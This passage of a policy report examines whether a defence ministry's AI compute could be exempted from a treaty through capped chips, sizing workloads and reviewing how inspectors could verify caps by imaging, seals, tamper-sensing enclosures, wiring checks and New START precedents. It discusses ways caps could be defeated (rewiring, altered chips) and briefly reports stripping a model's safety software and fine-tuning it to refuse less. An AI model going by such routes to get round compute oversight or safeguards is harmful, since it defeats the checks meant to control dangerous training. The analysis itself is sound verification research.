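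The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is closer to combat. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

The main missions would come up against different caps:

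| Mission | What it needs | Cap that binds first |
|---|---|---|
| Document analysis and translation | Many copies of a finished model, with text going in and out | Number of chips, or a quota on operations |
| Imagery triage | Modest models, with a lot of data coming in | Bandwidth |
| Cyber operations by many agents | A long working record for each agent | Memory, then number of chips |
| Fine-tuning on secret data | Room for everything the training changes | Memory |
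| Training a new frontier model | Thousands of chips working as one machine | Cluster size and bandwidth |

### A 671-billion-parameter model on 16 chips

DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient example for sizing the hardware because anyone can download it and outsiders have measured how fast it runs. At eight bits per parameter, its 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so about 600 remain for users' conversations. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, each token in a conversation takes up roughly 70 kilobytes, so two hundred conversations of 10,000 tokens each would need 140 gigabytes.

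The developers of SGLang, open-source software for running language models, tested V3 on H100s in 2025. When they spread it over 72 chips, every eight chips generated about 22,000 tokens a second, 5.2 times as many as eight chips generated when working in groups of 16. This implies about 8,600 tokens a second for a group of 16. The group also has to process users' questions and documents, so half that rate is a fairer estimate. At 20 tokens a second per user, 16 chips could serve about 200 people at once.

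By that measure, GenAI.mil needed little hardware at first. The War Department counted "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months. If there were 100 million, all sent during working hours, and each 500-token answer took 25 seconds, about 830 people would have been waiting at any moment. Four or five sets of 16 chips could handle that load.

Demand can grow far beyond that. If 2 million people each sent 20 prompts per working day, the platform would need about 170 sets, or 2,800 H100s. Reasoning models that wrote ten times as much before answering would raise that to 28,000. The range is wide because nobody outside the Pentagon knows how people use these tools, or how large the commercial models are. At eight bits per parameter, a model with more than about 1.2 trillion parameters would barely fit on 16 H100s.

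Maven's language-model work may need less computing than its importance suggests. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites a Pentagon official's statement that American forces used the system in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. Even at a million tokens of analysis per target, a deliberately high guess, one set of 16 chips could have generated all the text in that time.

### Why small sets waste chips

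The fivefold difference in SGLang's tests comes largely from the design of mixture-of-experts models like V3. Reading parameters from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, so it is efficient to read each parameter once and use it for many users' tokens at the same time.

A mixture of experts makes this sharing difficult because each token goes to only eight of the 256 experts in a layer. If 320 people are waiting for their next token, each expert has about ten tokens to process. An H100 needs roughly 300 tokens per expert to make full use of its 8-bit arithmetic, so around 9,500 people would have to use the set at once. The spare memory on 16 chips would then hold fewer than 1,000 tokens of conversation for each person.

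A larger set of chips solves both problems, but only if the links between them are fast. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its own service spread V3 over 144 chips to generate text. Each chip held two experts per layer, instead of the 16 it would hold in a set of 16 chips, so it had far fewer parameters to read at each step and most of its memory was free for conversations.

A cap on the size of fixed sets therefore also makes inference more expensive. By SGLang's figures, a ministry limited to sets of 16 would need about five times as many chips to generate the same amount of text. That probably overstates the penalty, because some of the improvement came from better software that small sets could also use. Sets of 128 would avoid most of the penalty, but the MIRI draft would not allow sets that large.

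The extra chips are also a problem for the treaty. If negotiators tighten the limit on set size, they can expect requests for a larger pool. A ministry that could have managed with 560 H100s in large sets might ask for 2,800 in small ones. If its engineers later found a way around the cap, they would have five times as much computing capacity for training.

An operations quota might interfere less with inference than the earlier estimates for licensed chips implied, because those estimates assumed that inference keeps a chip as busy as training does. V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token, so 16 chips generating 8,600 tokens a second run at only 4% of their 16-bit peak, compared with around 40% in training. A meter that counted operations could therefore allow constant text generation with a tenth of the operations that constant training would use. Petrie's licence counts clock cycles,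 which would not reflect this difference.

Even so, a quota would not be a good barrier to training. Ten thousand H100s working at 4% of peak for a year perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 12 times the MIRI limit. Larger sets also use their chips more fully, so the advantage shrinks as inference becomes more efficient.

### Pictures and agents

Software that finds vehicles or buildings in images can be much smaller than a language model, and many copies can work on different images. The difficulty is getting the images to the chips. At one megabit per second, the limit in Scher and Thiergart's example, a ten-gigabyte satellite image would take 22 hours to arrive, and high-definition video from a single drone would probably exceed the limit.

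Negotiators could allow fast traffic into each set and restrict only what comes out. That would not have helped with Condor's radar work, because the finished pictures were large, but triage produces little more than a label and some coordinates. An analyst who wants to see the picture can fetch it from the archive. Training would still be slow, because each set has to send out its changes to the model. Classified networks already use data diodes, fibre links with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, and an inspector could check a diode without seeing the data.

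Cyber operations depend more on memory. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using software tools and reading the results. If an agent attacking or defending a network keeps a record of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs about seven gigabytes to store it. Allowing for some working memory, one set of 16 chips could run about 70 such agents, and a thousand would need 14 or 15 sets. The agents exchange mainly text, so slow links would not hinder them much.

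*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) gives some evidence of what such agents could do. It describes a test that Anthropic carried out with US intelligence agencies. An official said the model identified vulnerabilities within hours, but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner made a stronger claim, that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". In both accounts, the agencies only needed to run an already trained model.

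### Fine-tuning on secret data

The Pentagon also plans to let AI companies train copies of their models on classified material in secure data centres, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Previously, models on classified networks could use a surveillance report to answer a question but did not retain it. The Pentagon would first test the training on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

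Fine-tuning of this kind takes little computation. Suppose an agency wanted to train V3 on 10 billion tokens, the equivalent of 20 million messages of 500 tokens each. Using six operations per active parameter per token, the run would take

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 10 × 10^9 ≈ 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

Sixteen H100s at 40% of peak would finish the run in about four days. They might not reach 40% on a mixture-of-experts model, but even at 10% the run would take only 16 days. The run would also use well under 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval.

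Memory is the main obstacle, because updating every parameter of V3 would take 10.7 terabytes of memory, more than eight times what 16 H100s have. Using lower precision or ordinary server memory would reduce the shortfall but probably not eliminate it.

An agency could train an adapter instead. This method leaves the original parameters alone and adds a small correction to each of the model's large tables of numbers. If a table W has d rows and k columns, the correction is the product of two thin tables, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns:

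W′ = W + BA

The agency trains only A and B, which together have r(d + k) numbers. A typical expert's table in V3 is 7,168 by 2,048, or 14.7 million numbers. With r = 16, its adapter has about 147,000 numbers, or 1% as many. Adapters of that size for the whole model would take about 107 gigabytes during training, which fits beside the 671 gigabytes of fixed parameters.

Adapters are good at teaching a model a format, a writing style or a specialised task. They seem to be less good at teaching it a large body of new facts, though an agency can partly compensate by letting the model search the documents when it answers. The agency could also fully retrain a smaller model. A 70-billion-parameter model would just about fit in the memory of 16 chips, which would take just under eight days to process the same 10 billion tokens.

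To update every parameter of V3 in the standard way, an agency would need a fixed set of about 136 H100s. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, that set would take under three months to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than 20 years to reach 10^26. A treaty that banned only the largest runs could easily allow a few sets of this size for secret fine-tuning, but the MIRI draft could not allow them unless inspectors checked the work.

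### Would the services accept it?

The case for capped hardware is that most missions require inference, not training, and that companies already do the expensive training. The May agreements cover deploying the companies' models, and even the plan for classified data starts with a finished model. The Pentagon does not appear to be planning to train a frontier model from scratch, which is what the caps are meant to prevent.

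A ministry that can't train its own models depends on suppliers who may refuse its terms. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. Michael's answer was to buy from several companies, which a ministry with capped hardware could still do.

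The services would also want room for a surge in demand. Michael said in June that monthly AI users had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). A ministry that had agreed to a fixed number of chips before that rise would have wanted to renegotiate. War could increase demand even faster, so an agreement might let the ministry store spare capped chips. Inspectors would have to count those chips as part of the pool, and the chips would become outdated while stored.

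Secrecy is a further objection, because a rival could estimate from the number and arrangement of the chips how many analysts or agents the ministry could support. The services could reduce this risk by moving unclassified work such as GenAI.mil out of the exempted pool and accepting workload inspection for it. But they might refuse, because even unclassified prompts about logistics and planning might be useful to an enemy.

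Defense officials' strongest objection to a hardware cap would probably be that it limits training their own models. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. The request suggests that officials want models that behave differently from the commercial versions. They could get much of that difference by fine-tuning on capped hardware, if they had access to the model's parameters.

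According to Graham, the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for slower AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". This objection is weaker against a treaty that limited Chinese forces equally, provided inspectors could verify the limits. On the evidence so far, capped chips would be an expensive inconvenience for most of the Pentagon's language-model work. The services could fairly say that the inconvenience would grow if they came to rely on models too large for the permitted sets.

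### Dangerous models trained elsewhere

A cap on training does not control which finished models the chips run. A ministry could obtain a dangerous model from a company that trained it before the agreement, from a hidden data centre or by theft, and run it in the exempted pool. Workload inspection might reveal this, but the exemption rules out such inspection.

Slow network links would not keep the model out either, because someone could carry it into the building on a disk. Searching for disks would not solve this, because a ministry needs to bring in new models for legitimate work, and inspectors could not tell a permitted model from a prohibited one without examining the file.

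The pool could also run many agents at once. By the estimate for cyber operations, 10,000 H100s in sets of 16 could support roughly 44,000, all using a model as large as V3. Limiting the number of chips would reduce the number of agents, but a limit strict enough to prevent a large cyber operation would also prevent much of the permitted document work. A memory cap would exclude the largest models, but a smaller model might still be dangerous.

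OpenAI's contract provides some protection, because the company runs the models itself and can update the software that looks for prohibited uses. But a ministry with its own copy of the parameters could remove the safety software and fine-tune the model to refuse less. A foreign inspector would need some access to the workload to confirm that safeguards were running.

The agreement would therefore have to stop dangerous models at the training stage, in both civilian and hidden data centres. If it succeeded, the exempted pool would have only models that already existed, plus whatever improvement its owners could get from fine-tuning and longer inference. Those would include models like Mythos, which was finding weaknesses in classified networks before any such agreement existed.

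## Checking a capped chip: imaging experiments and sealed enclosures

A capped accelerator can look identical to an uncapped one. An inspector who isn't allowed to see the workload must verify from the hardware that the design contains the cap, that the delivered chips match the design, and that nobody has altered them since.

The easiest check is to try to exceed the cap, for example by connecting two chips from different fixed sets and measuring how fast data passes between them. But a chip could pass this test and still respond to a hidden command that lifts the limit. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that quick screening methods offer limited protection against alterations that leave a part's normal behaviour unchanged. Inspectors have to look inside the chip to rule out such alterations.

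### Reviewing the design

Engineers describe a chip's logic in code, and software turns the code into a layout, a file that gives the shape and position of everything on each layer. The factory makes the chip from the layout. An inspector would read the code for the circuits that enforce the cap, use software to prove that no input can switch them off, and confirm that the layout matches the code.

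This is manageable for a small circuit but much harder for a whole H100, because data might leave by a route that nobody thought to block. Chip companies would also resist giving a foreign government the complete layout of a current product, and a defence ministry would worry that inspectors might find weaknesses to exploit in a war.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose making the parts that enforce the rules fully open source, so that every party can audit them. The manufacturer could then keep the rest of the accelerator secret, as long as every connection to the outside passes through the audited part. A cap that consists of missing circuits needs even less review, because the inspector has to confirm that the chip has no fast port of any kind but does not need to know how the rest works.

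### Comparing chips with their layouts

The established way to check a finished chip against its layout destroys the chip. Technicians remove material to expose the layers and photograph them with an electron microscope. Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany tested how well this works in a 2023 study called "Red Team vs. Blue Team".

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test on chips from four generations of manufacturing, 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where a smaller number means denser circuits. The team could not alter finished chips, so the designer, Thorben Moos, altered the layouts, creating 40 small differences between the chips and the altered layouts. Puschner's team had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

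The team took several thousand images of the chips' lowest layers. Software then compared each standard cell, a ready-made block that performs a simple logical operation, with its counterpart in the layout. It found 37 of the 40 changes, including all of those on the three older chips. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells. The software also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. The researchers expect better results from a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips.

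*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same pictures with a method that missed none of the planted changes. It also found that some cells with different functions look identical or nearly so, most often at 28 nm, so better images may not be enough to reveal every change. Designers can identify these cells in advance and leave them out of a chip that has to pass inspection.

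Checking an accelerator would take much more work. If an H100 contains five billion standard cells, which is only a guess, the Bochum false-alarm rate would produce about 1.7 million false alarms. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need 28,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. The H100 is also made with a process several generations beyond 28 nm.

Both studies assumed an honest designer and an attacker who changed the design on its way to the factory or once it was there. Under a treaty, one government might control the designer, the factory and the defence ministry. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence exists against an attacker with essentially unrestricted control of production. But a government that uses this control to defeat a cap still has to alter enough chips for a large training run, so a random sample has a fair chance of including an altered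 chip.

### X-ray images from the Paul Scherrer Institute

X-rays can show a chip's wiring without grinding it away. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) describe a method their team developed at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. It uses a synchrotron, a large machine that produces very bright X-rays. The beam passes through a small spot on the chip, and a detector records how the wiring scatters it. The chip then moves slightly, so the next spot overlaps the last. Software works out the three-dimensional structure that best fits the recordings from many spots and angles.

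In *Chip Scan*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) tested whether the method could expose an alteration. Like the Bochum team, they changed the layout instead of the chip, putting a fake pattern into a small part of the lowest wiring layer. Software found the mismatch automatically.

The institute has since produced much sharper images. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz, 2024) reports imaging a commercial 7 nm-generation chip at 4 nm resolution, enough to study individual transistors. But the sample was less than five micrometres across, and the researchers had to cut it out of the chip with an ion beam, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*.

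That resolution is probably sufficient for chips at 5 nm and somewhat below. The generation names no longer refer to any real dimension, and Levi and Aeppli put the finest wiring in leading processors at tens of nanometres apart. The difficulty is the area. An H100 measures about 800 square millimetres. A layer of it one micrometre thick, which is only part of the wiring, contains

800 × 10^12 nm² × 1,000 nm ÷ (4 nm)³ ≈ 1.25 × 10^16 elements

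at a resolution of 4 nm. The 2024 experiment recorded 14,000 elements a second, 170 times faster than earlier work, and at that speed the layer would take about 28,000 years.

The table extends this estimate to two earlier scans. Its last column assumes that new X-ray sources and optics will one day provide 10,000 times the flux, as Levi and Aeppli hope, and that scanning will speed up in proportion.

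| Resolution | Area scanned | Scanning speed | Time for an 800 mm² chip | Time with 10,000 times the flux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 nm | Square 0.3 mm wide | 30 hours for the area | 30 years | 27 hours |
| 19 nm | Circle 0.04 mm wide | 60 hours for the area | 4,400 years | 5 months |
| 4 nm | Sample under 0.005 mm wide | 14,000 elements a second | 28,000 years (one-micrometre layer) | 2.8 years |

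Members of the same team still wrote in Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection. They are trying to speed up the scans by exploiting the regular, layered structure of chips.

An accelerator imaged this way is also unlikely to work in a server afterwards, even though the method is called "non-destructive". The X-rays penetrate only about 30 micrometres, so the chip would have to come out of its package, and its silicon would probably have to be thinned.

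Not every inspectorate can rely on a synchrotron either. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes attempts to build X-ray machines that fit in a laboratory, because chip factories need results within about a day. It cites designs with resolutions of 100 to 150 nm, which might show whether a large block of circuits is missing but would not reveal a single altered cell.

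### Which caps an image can confirm

How much detail an inspector needs to see depends on the cap. A fast port's circuits form a block large enough to recognise in an ordinary photograph of a bare chip, and hobbyists publish such photographs of commercial processors. If the treaty requires chips without these ports, the inspector can open a few chips and look for the blocks under an optical microscope.

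A cap that would suit a weapons laboratory is to leave out the chip's low-precision circuits. These are smaller, but they would normally appear in every compute unit, and a chip useful for training would need them in many units. Inspectors would therefore need to check only a few units in fine detail. If half the units had the circuit, the chance that ten chosen at random would all lack it is about one in a thousand.

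Caps set by fuses are harder to verify with imaging. An inspector could find the fuses and see which ones the manufacturer had burned, but would also have to confirm that they control every relevant circuit. That could mean tracing fine wiring across much of the chip, where a change to a few cells might defeat the cap. Imaging cannot verify a cap in firmware, because firmware is stored as data.

One way around this is to move the cap out of the accelerator and into a simple chip made with old technology. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a set needs only one megabit a second to the outside world, which a 90 nm chip could easily handle. Inspectors could compare such a chip with its layout much as the Bochum team did, and its designers could avoid the cells that look alike. The set could then use ordinary accelerators. But inspectors would have to be certain that the small chip was the only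 way for data to leave the set, and that depends on the enclosure around the set.

### Seals and fingerprints

A seal, the simplest form of tamper evidence, is a wire, label or lock that someone must break to open a cabinet. The IAEA uses seals to show that nobody has opened a container of nuclear material between visits. Seals are cheap and reveal nothing about a workload, but researchers have often defeated them in laboratory tests, including widely used types. An unbroken seal is therefore weak evidence that a government with time and a good workshop has not opened the cabinet.

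Fingerprints, which engineers call physical unclonable functions, make a seal or a chip harder to replace with a copy. They come from small random manufacturing variations that even the manufacturer cannot reproduce at will, such as the positions of reflective particles in a blob of resin or the pattern of ones and zeros in a memory circuit when it powers on. An inspector measures the fingerprint before delivery and again at each visit. If the measurements differ by more than heat and ageing can explain, someone has probably swapped the part.

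Researchers have predicted or copied some electronic fingerprints that were described as "unclonable". A matching fingerprint also shows only that the part is the original. If the fingerprint comes from a memory circuit in one corner of a chip, somebody could alter the board around the chip without changing the reading. A fingerprint taken from the enclosure is more useful, because opening the enclosure would change the fingerprint.

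*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes a system that relies first on guards, controlled access and inspections, and never on seals, fingerprints or signing keys alone to protect against tampering. A military site already has guards, but they work for the host, so the inspectors would need their own cameras or staff at the door.

### Enclosures that respond to tampering

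An active enclosure responds when someone opens it. The usual benchmark is FIPS 140-3, a US government standard with four security levels for devices that hold cryptographic keys. Level 2 requires tamper evidence, such as a seal. Level 4 requires a complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases the keys. The device must also cope with abnormal voltages and temperatures, which an attacker might use to make it malfunction. IBM has sold cards that met Level 4 of this standard or its predecessors since the late 1990s, and banks use them to protect payments.

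Tamper-sensing enclosures are an old and commercially proven technology, but only for small devices. An H100 can use 700 watts, many times more than a cryptographic card, and two servers holding 16 H100s use about 20 kilowatts. Their enclosure would have to let that heat out and let power and data in without leaving a gap in its sensor coverage. The servers would also need repairs, and replacing a failed fan could look much like tampering. The sensors would need a battery to keep working during shipping and power cuts.

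A Level 4 certificate means that a device withstood testing by an accredited laboratory. An intelligence agency has more money than the laboratory and can practise on as many copies as it likes. Ansari therefore argues that a treaty should aim for tamper evidence comparable to the IAEA's safeguards rather than hardware that nobody can break into.

### The flexHEG design

The most developed proposal for enclosing accelerators is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each accelerator sits in an enclosure with its memory and a smaller processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the smaller processor, which can block it, encrypt it or check it against rules.

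If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, a mechanism wipes the chips' secrets, including the private key with which the accelerator signs claims about itself. The chip can then no longer produce a signature for an inspector. In the 2024 version, the mechanism also destroyed the accelerator by blowing many fuses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes that step optional and keeps the tamper response separate from the smaller processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Both changes would help reassure a defence ministry that fears its chips could be disabled from abroad.

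Two other features suit an exempted defence pool. Petrie and colleagues suggest that every three months chips might have to install updated rules signed by an agreed number of parties, but could always return to a permanently approved minimum, such as a limit on cluster size. A ministry could run its chips on that minimum alone and never install another update. The chips should also be able to work in a building with no outside connection.

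The 2025 design allows several accelerators to share one enclosure and one guarantee processor, its name for the smaller chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also considers adapting the network interface controller, which connects a server to the network, to serve as the guarantee processor. Putting the accelerators and the network interface in one enclosure would leave no exposed link between them for an attacker to target. A whole fixed set could sit in a sealed cabinet with a single slow connection to the outside.

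The guarantee processor handles everything the accelerator receives and sends, so a ministry would want proof that the processor keeps no copy of that data. Petrie and colleagues answer that the design would be open source, that the owner could compile the firmware from published code, and that the chip would send nothing out without the owner's permission. But the owner would still have to confirm that the processor in the enclosure matches the published design, which is the same imaging problem the inspectors face. This is another reason to build the processor with older technology where speed allows.

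FlexHEG is far from ready. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but uncertain how secure it could be. They were building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, and did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Ansari's judgment that on-chip metering still needs research covers flexHEG too. He adds that nobody has published how much performance is lost by passing all of an accelerator's data through one processor, and that this processor is a single point of failure. Work on the enclosures continues, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites a 2026 design by Happel.

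Ansari cites a forecast that such chips would take four years to spread through the market. A defence pool might not have to wait that long, because it uses thousands of chips rather than millions, and the manufacturer could build them in one special batch. However, nobody appears to have shown publicly that such an enclosure would survive a determined attack by a state.

### Cables and switches

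Inspectors could check a cap on cluster size much sooner if the cap depended on how the chips were wired. Suppose a ministry has 10,000 H100s, capped at sets of 16, or 625 pairs of eight-chip servers. If each server has eight fast network cards, as DeepSeek's did, eight cables can connect the two servers in each pair directly. The hall then needs 5,000 fast cables and no fast switches, which route data among many servers. An inspector who finds a fast switch, or a fast cable between pairs, has found a violation without learning anything about the workload.

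To make this easier to see, negotiators could ban the optical parts needed for links longer than a few metres, which is as far as copper cables reach at these speeds. They could also require each pair to be in its own locked cabinet. The strictest version would limit a set to the eight chips in one server and ban fast network cards. However, eight H100s do not have quite enough memory for DeepSeek-V3, so this would exclude some of the models that a ministry already wants to run.

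*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that relies on inspections of this type, in which inspectors confirm that devices are correctly wired and installed but do not examine the silicon in depth. The equipment could in principle come from off-the-shelf parts, and it fits existing accelerators, so a state would not have to replace the chips it already owns.

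The operator can get around this by rewiring the hall. Once connected, 10,000 H100s would need nearly ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP, but less than three days to reach 10^24. Under a treaty that bans only the largest runs, unannounced inspections every few months could be enough. With notice, the operator could save the partly trained model, restore the original cabling, and resume training the following week. A treaty with MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP would need constant observation, by cameras on the racks or seals on every unused port, because a prohibited run could start and finish between visits.

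As Scher and Thiergart acknowledge, a government that left the treaty could simply reconnect its chips. If the chips lacked fast ports, it would have to make or buy new chips. Negotiators might accept limits on wiring in an early agreement and require that the next generation of chips lack fast ports.

Inspectors could supplement visits with a device on each set's outgoing line. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* discusses several schemes that record a cluster's traffic, including network taps, and its own method uses such records as evidence of what the computers have done. A ministry would reject such recording for secret work, but checking a cap requires only a byte count. None of these devices would detect a second, hidden cable, and the paper does not cover undeclared computers.

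### Whose instruments, and whose sample

Each side in an inspection has reason to distrust what the other supplies. The host will suspect that a foreign camera or traffic meter contains a transmitter. If the host supplies the equipment instead, the inspector will suspect that it gives false readings. A host that picks the chips for imaging can also hand over unaltered ones and keep the altered ones in the racks.

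Letting the inspector choose chips at random solves only the last problem. Inspectors should also take their sample when the chips arrive, before anyone installs them. A chip that has processed secret data may hold traces of it in its fuses or on its board's memory chips, and a ministry might rather destroy the chip than hand it over. Once the chips are installed, inspectors would have to rely on fingerprints and enclosures to show that they came from the sampled batch.

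The choice of laboratory is also a problem. Inspectors who took a chip home could copy its design, and images made by the host might be fake. Levi and Aeppli write in their subtitle that "no trade secret or hardware trojan can hide" from their X-rays, which would help inspectors but worry chip companies. A neutral laboratory with both sides present would help. Its software could keep the images from leaving and report only whether the sample matched the approved layout. Both sides would have to trust that software, but they could study it beforehand. The Bochum team has already published its images, layouts and algorithms for anyone to test.

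For equipment that stays in the hall, the inspectors could bring several identical devices. The host would choose some to take apart and others to install, and would keep them all afterwards so that no hidden recorder could leave with the inspectors. This protects the host only if its engineers can recognise a hidden circuit. Simpler devices are therefore better, and a padlock is best where it is enough.

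*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design that needs no chip trusted by both sides. It confines the security-critical work to minimal components that each side can secure for itself. The same approach could work for a bandwidth cap if each side built its own limiter and the line out of each set passed through both, so that the stricter limit applied. The host would encrypt its data before it reached the inspector's limiter, which could then measure only the amount and timing of the traffic. Daley's warning about patterns of activity would still apply, but the host could hide the pattern by sending meaningless data whenever it had nothing to transmit, keeping the stream constant. This would take almost no resources at one megabit a second.

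## Converted bombers and missile tubes under New START

An inspector of capped chips must confirm that the chips lack a capability without learning what their owner does with them. American and Russian inspectors did much the same for nuclear forces under New START, which was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. The treaty let each country convert a bomber or a submarine's launch tube so that it could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, and then stop counting it toward the treaty's limits. But Russia complained for years that the United States could undo its conversions, and the treaty had no way to settle the dispute.

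### Leaving the count

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains that the two sides added the limit of 800 to make it harder to "break out" of the treaty by keeping spare launchers ready to load. It also describes two ways to remove a weapon from the count.

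One option under New START was to eliminate a bomber. A country could cut off its wing or tail, or cut the fuselage in two, at a place that was "obviously not an assembly joint". It then left the pieces in the open for 60 days, where satellites could see them.

Conversion was gentler. The bomber or submarine stayed in service, and its owner could use it for anything the treaty allowed. The owner only had to make the bomber or tube incapable of employing nuclear weapons, using a procedure whose results the other side could confirm. This usually took three steps:

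1. The owner notified the other side of its procedure, which it could take from the treaty's list or devise itself. If the other side had questions about a new procedure, the two discussed it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body for treaty problems. The owner might show drawings and photographs there, or agree to a demonstration on site.
2. After converting the first item of a type, the owner held an exhibition. The other side could see what had changed and learn how to recognise later conversions.
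3. After each conversion, inspectors had 30 days in which they could come and look. A converted bomber had to stay on the ground at a viewing site during that time, and a submarine had to be available at its base.

None of these steps required disclosing flight plans, patrol routes or targets. A defence ministry could do something similar with capped chips by exhibiting the first cluster of each type, then leaving every new data hall idle for 30 days before loading any secret data. If the chips last five years, the idle period would take up less than 2% of their working life.

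The treaty also required a country's nuclear and conventional bombers of the same type to differ in ways that satellites or inspectors could observe. If a country converted every bomber of a type, that type no longer counted toward the treaty's limits, as negotiators expected with the American B-1B. The same approach would help with chips, because if a ministry owned only the capped version of an accelerator, inspectors would not have to worry about uncapped copies in nearby racks.

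### Russia's 56 launchers and 41 bombers

The United States declared that it had met the limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018. Three weeks later, according to TASS's *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty*, the Russian foreign ministry objected that the United States had done so partly by "unilaterally excluding" 56 launchers for Trident II submarine missiles and 41 B-52H bombers. Russia could not confirm that these were unfit for nuclear weapons. It also objected that the United States had stopped counting four training silos.

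The figures are consistent with American data. The United States had 14 missile submarines with 24 launch tubes each, for a total of 336. It disabled four tubes on each submarine, or 56 in all, leaving the 280 that the U.S. State Department listed. Kristensen (2018), in *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*, found that the Navy had disabled the last 20 tubes by September 2017.

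The State Department's data also list 41 B-52Hs equipped for non-nuclear weapons. The active fleet has 76 B-52Hs, and the same data show 46 that still counted as nuclear bombers, so only about 30 of the 41 belong to the active fleet. The other 11 were presumably in storage.

The dispute affected whether the United States was within the limit. In 2023 it declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, according to HSToday's *U.S. Releases Nuclear Weapons Data, Urges Russia to Reciprocate*. Counting the 56 tubes and 41 bombers would have raised the total to 897.

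Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in February 2019 that the converted systems could carry 1,286 warheads "in the worst-case scenario" (MPR News' *Russian official* (2019)). Kristensen's figures imply a maximum of eight warheads per Trident missile, so the tubes would account for 448. The remaining warheads would require about 20 nuclear weapons on every converted bomber, including those in storage. The treaty counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, which would make the total 489.

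### Whether a conversion had to be permanent

Under New START's protocol, a country could convert a launch tube by reducing its height or diameter until no missile would fit, or by removing parts needed for a launch, such as the gas generators that eject the missile. In *New START controversies* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2018), the arms control analyst Pavel Podvig writes that, as he understands it, the U.S. Navy removed the gas generators. A missile would still fit in the tube, so the Navy could presumably make the tube work again by putting the generators back.

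According to Podvig, the United States did not dispute this. It argued that the treaty never explicitly required conversions to be irreversible, and that Russia could keep checking the tubes through inspections for as long as the treaty lasted. Ryabkov said Russia had repeatedly asked for a verifiable way to rule out conversion back to nuclear use, and that the Americans had stonewalled.

Podvig at first thought Russia probably had a point, and suggested pouring concrete into the tubes. After reading the protocol's list of procedures, he decided Russia's case was weaker than he had thought but still had some merit. As he understood it, the treaty left the procedures loose partly because Russia had complained about the cost of converting and eliminating weapons under an earlier treaty.

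The text seems to favour the United States, because removing launch equipment was a permitted procedure. But the limit of 800 was meant to prevent a quick breakout, and a tube that needs only a few parts replaced could contribute to one. The treaty applied a test of permanence to accidents but not to conversions. It stopped counting a weapon that was damaged beyond repair, which, according to the American analysis, includes damage that would cost too much to repair.

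The Bilateral Consultative Commission could not resolve the dispute either. Russia could question a new procedure there and ask for a demonstration, but the United States could use the procedure without Russia's approval. In 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement that they agreed to disagree, but they never issued one.

The dispute over training silos looks easier to settle. The United States said the silos were replicas that could not launch a missile, and Podvig mostly agreed. He noted that one American base had offered the public a tour of its training silo, so it could presumably show it to Russian officials too.

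### When the inspections stopped

Both governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. This weakened the American position, which relied on Russia's right to keep inspecting. Despite the dispute, the two countries extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, but Russia repeated its complaint in May, according to The New Daily (2021).

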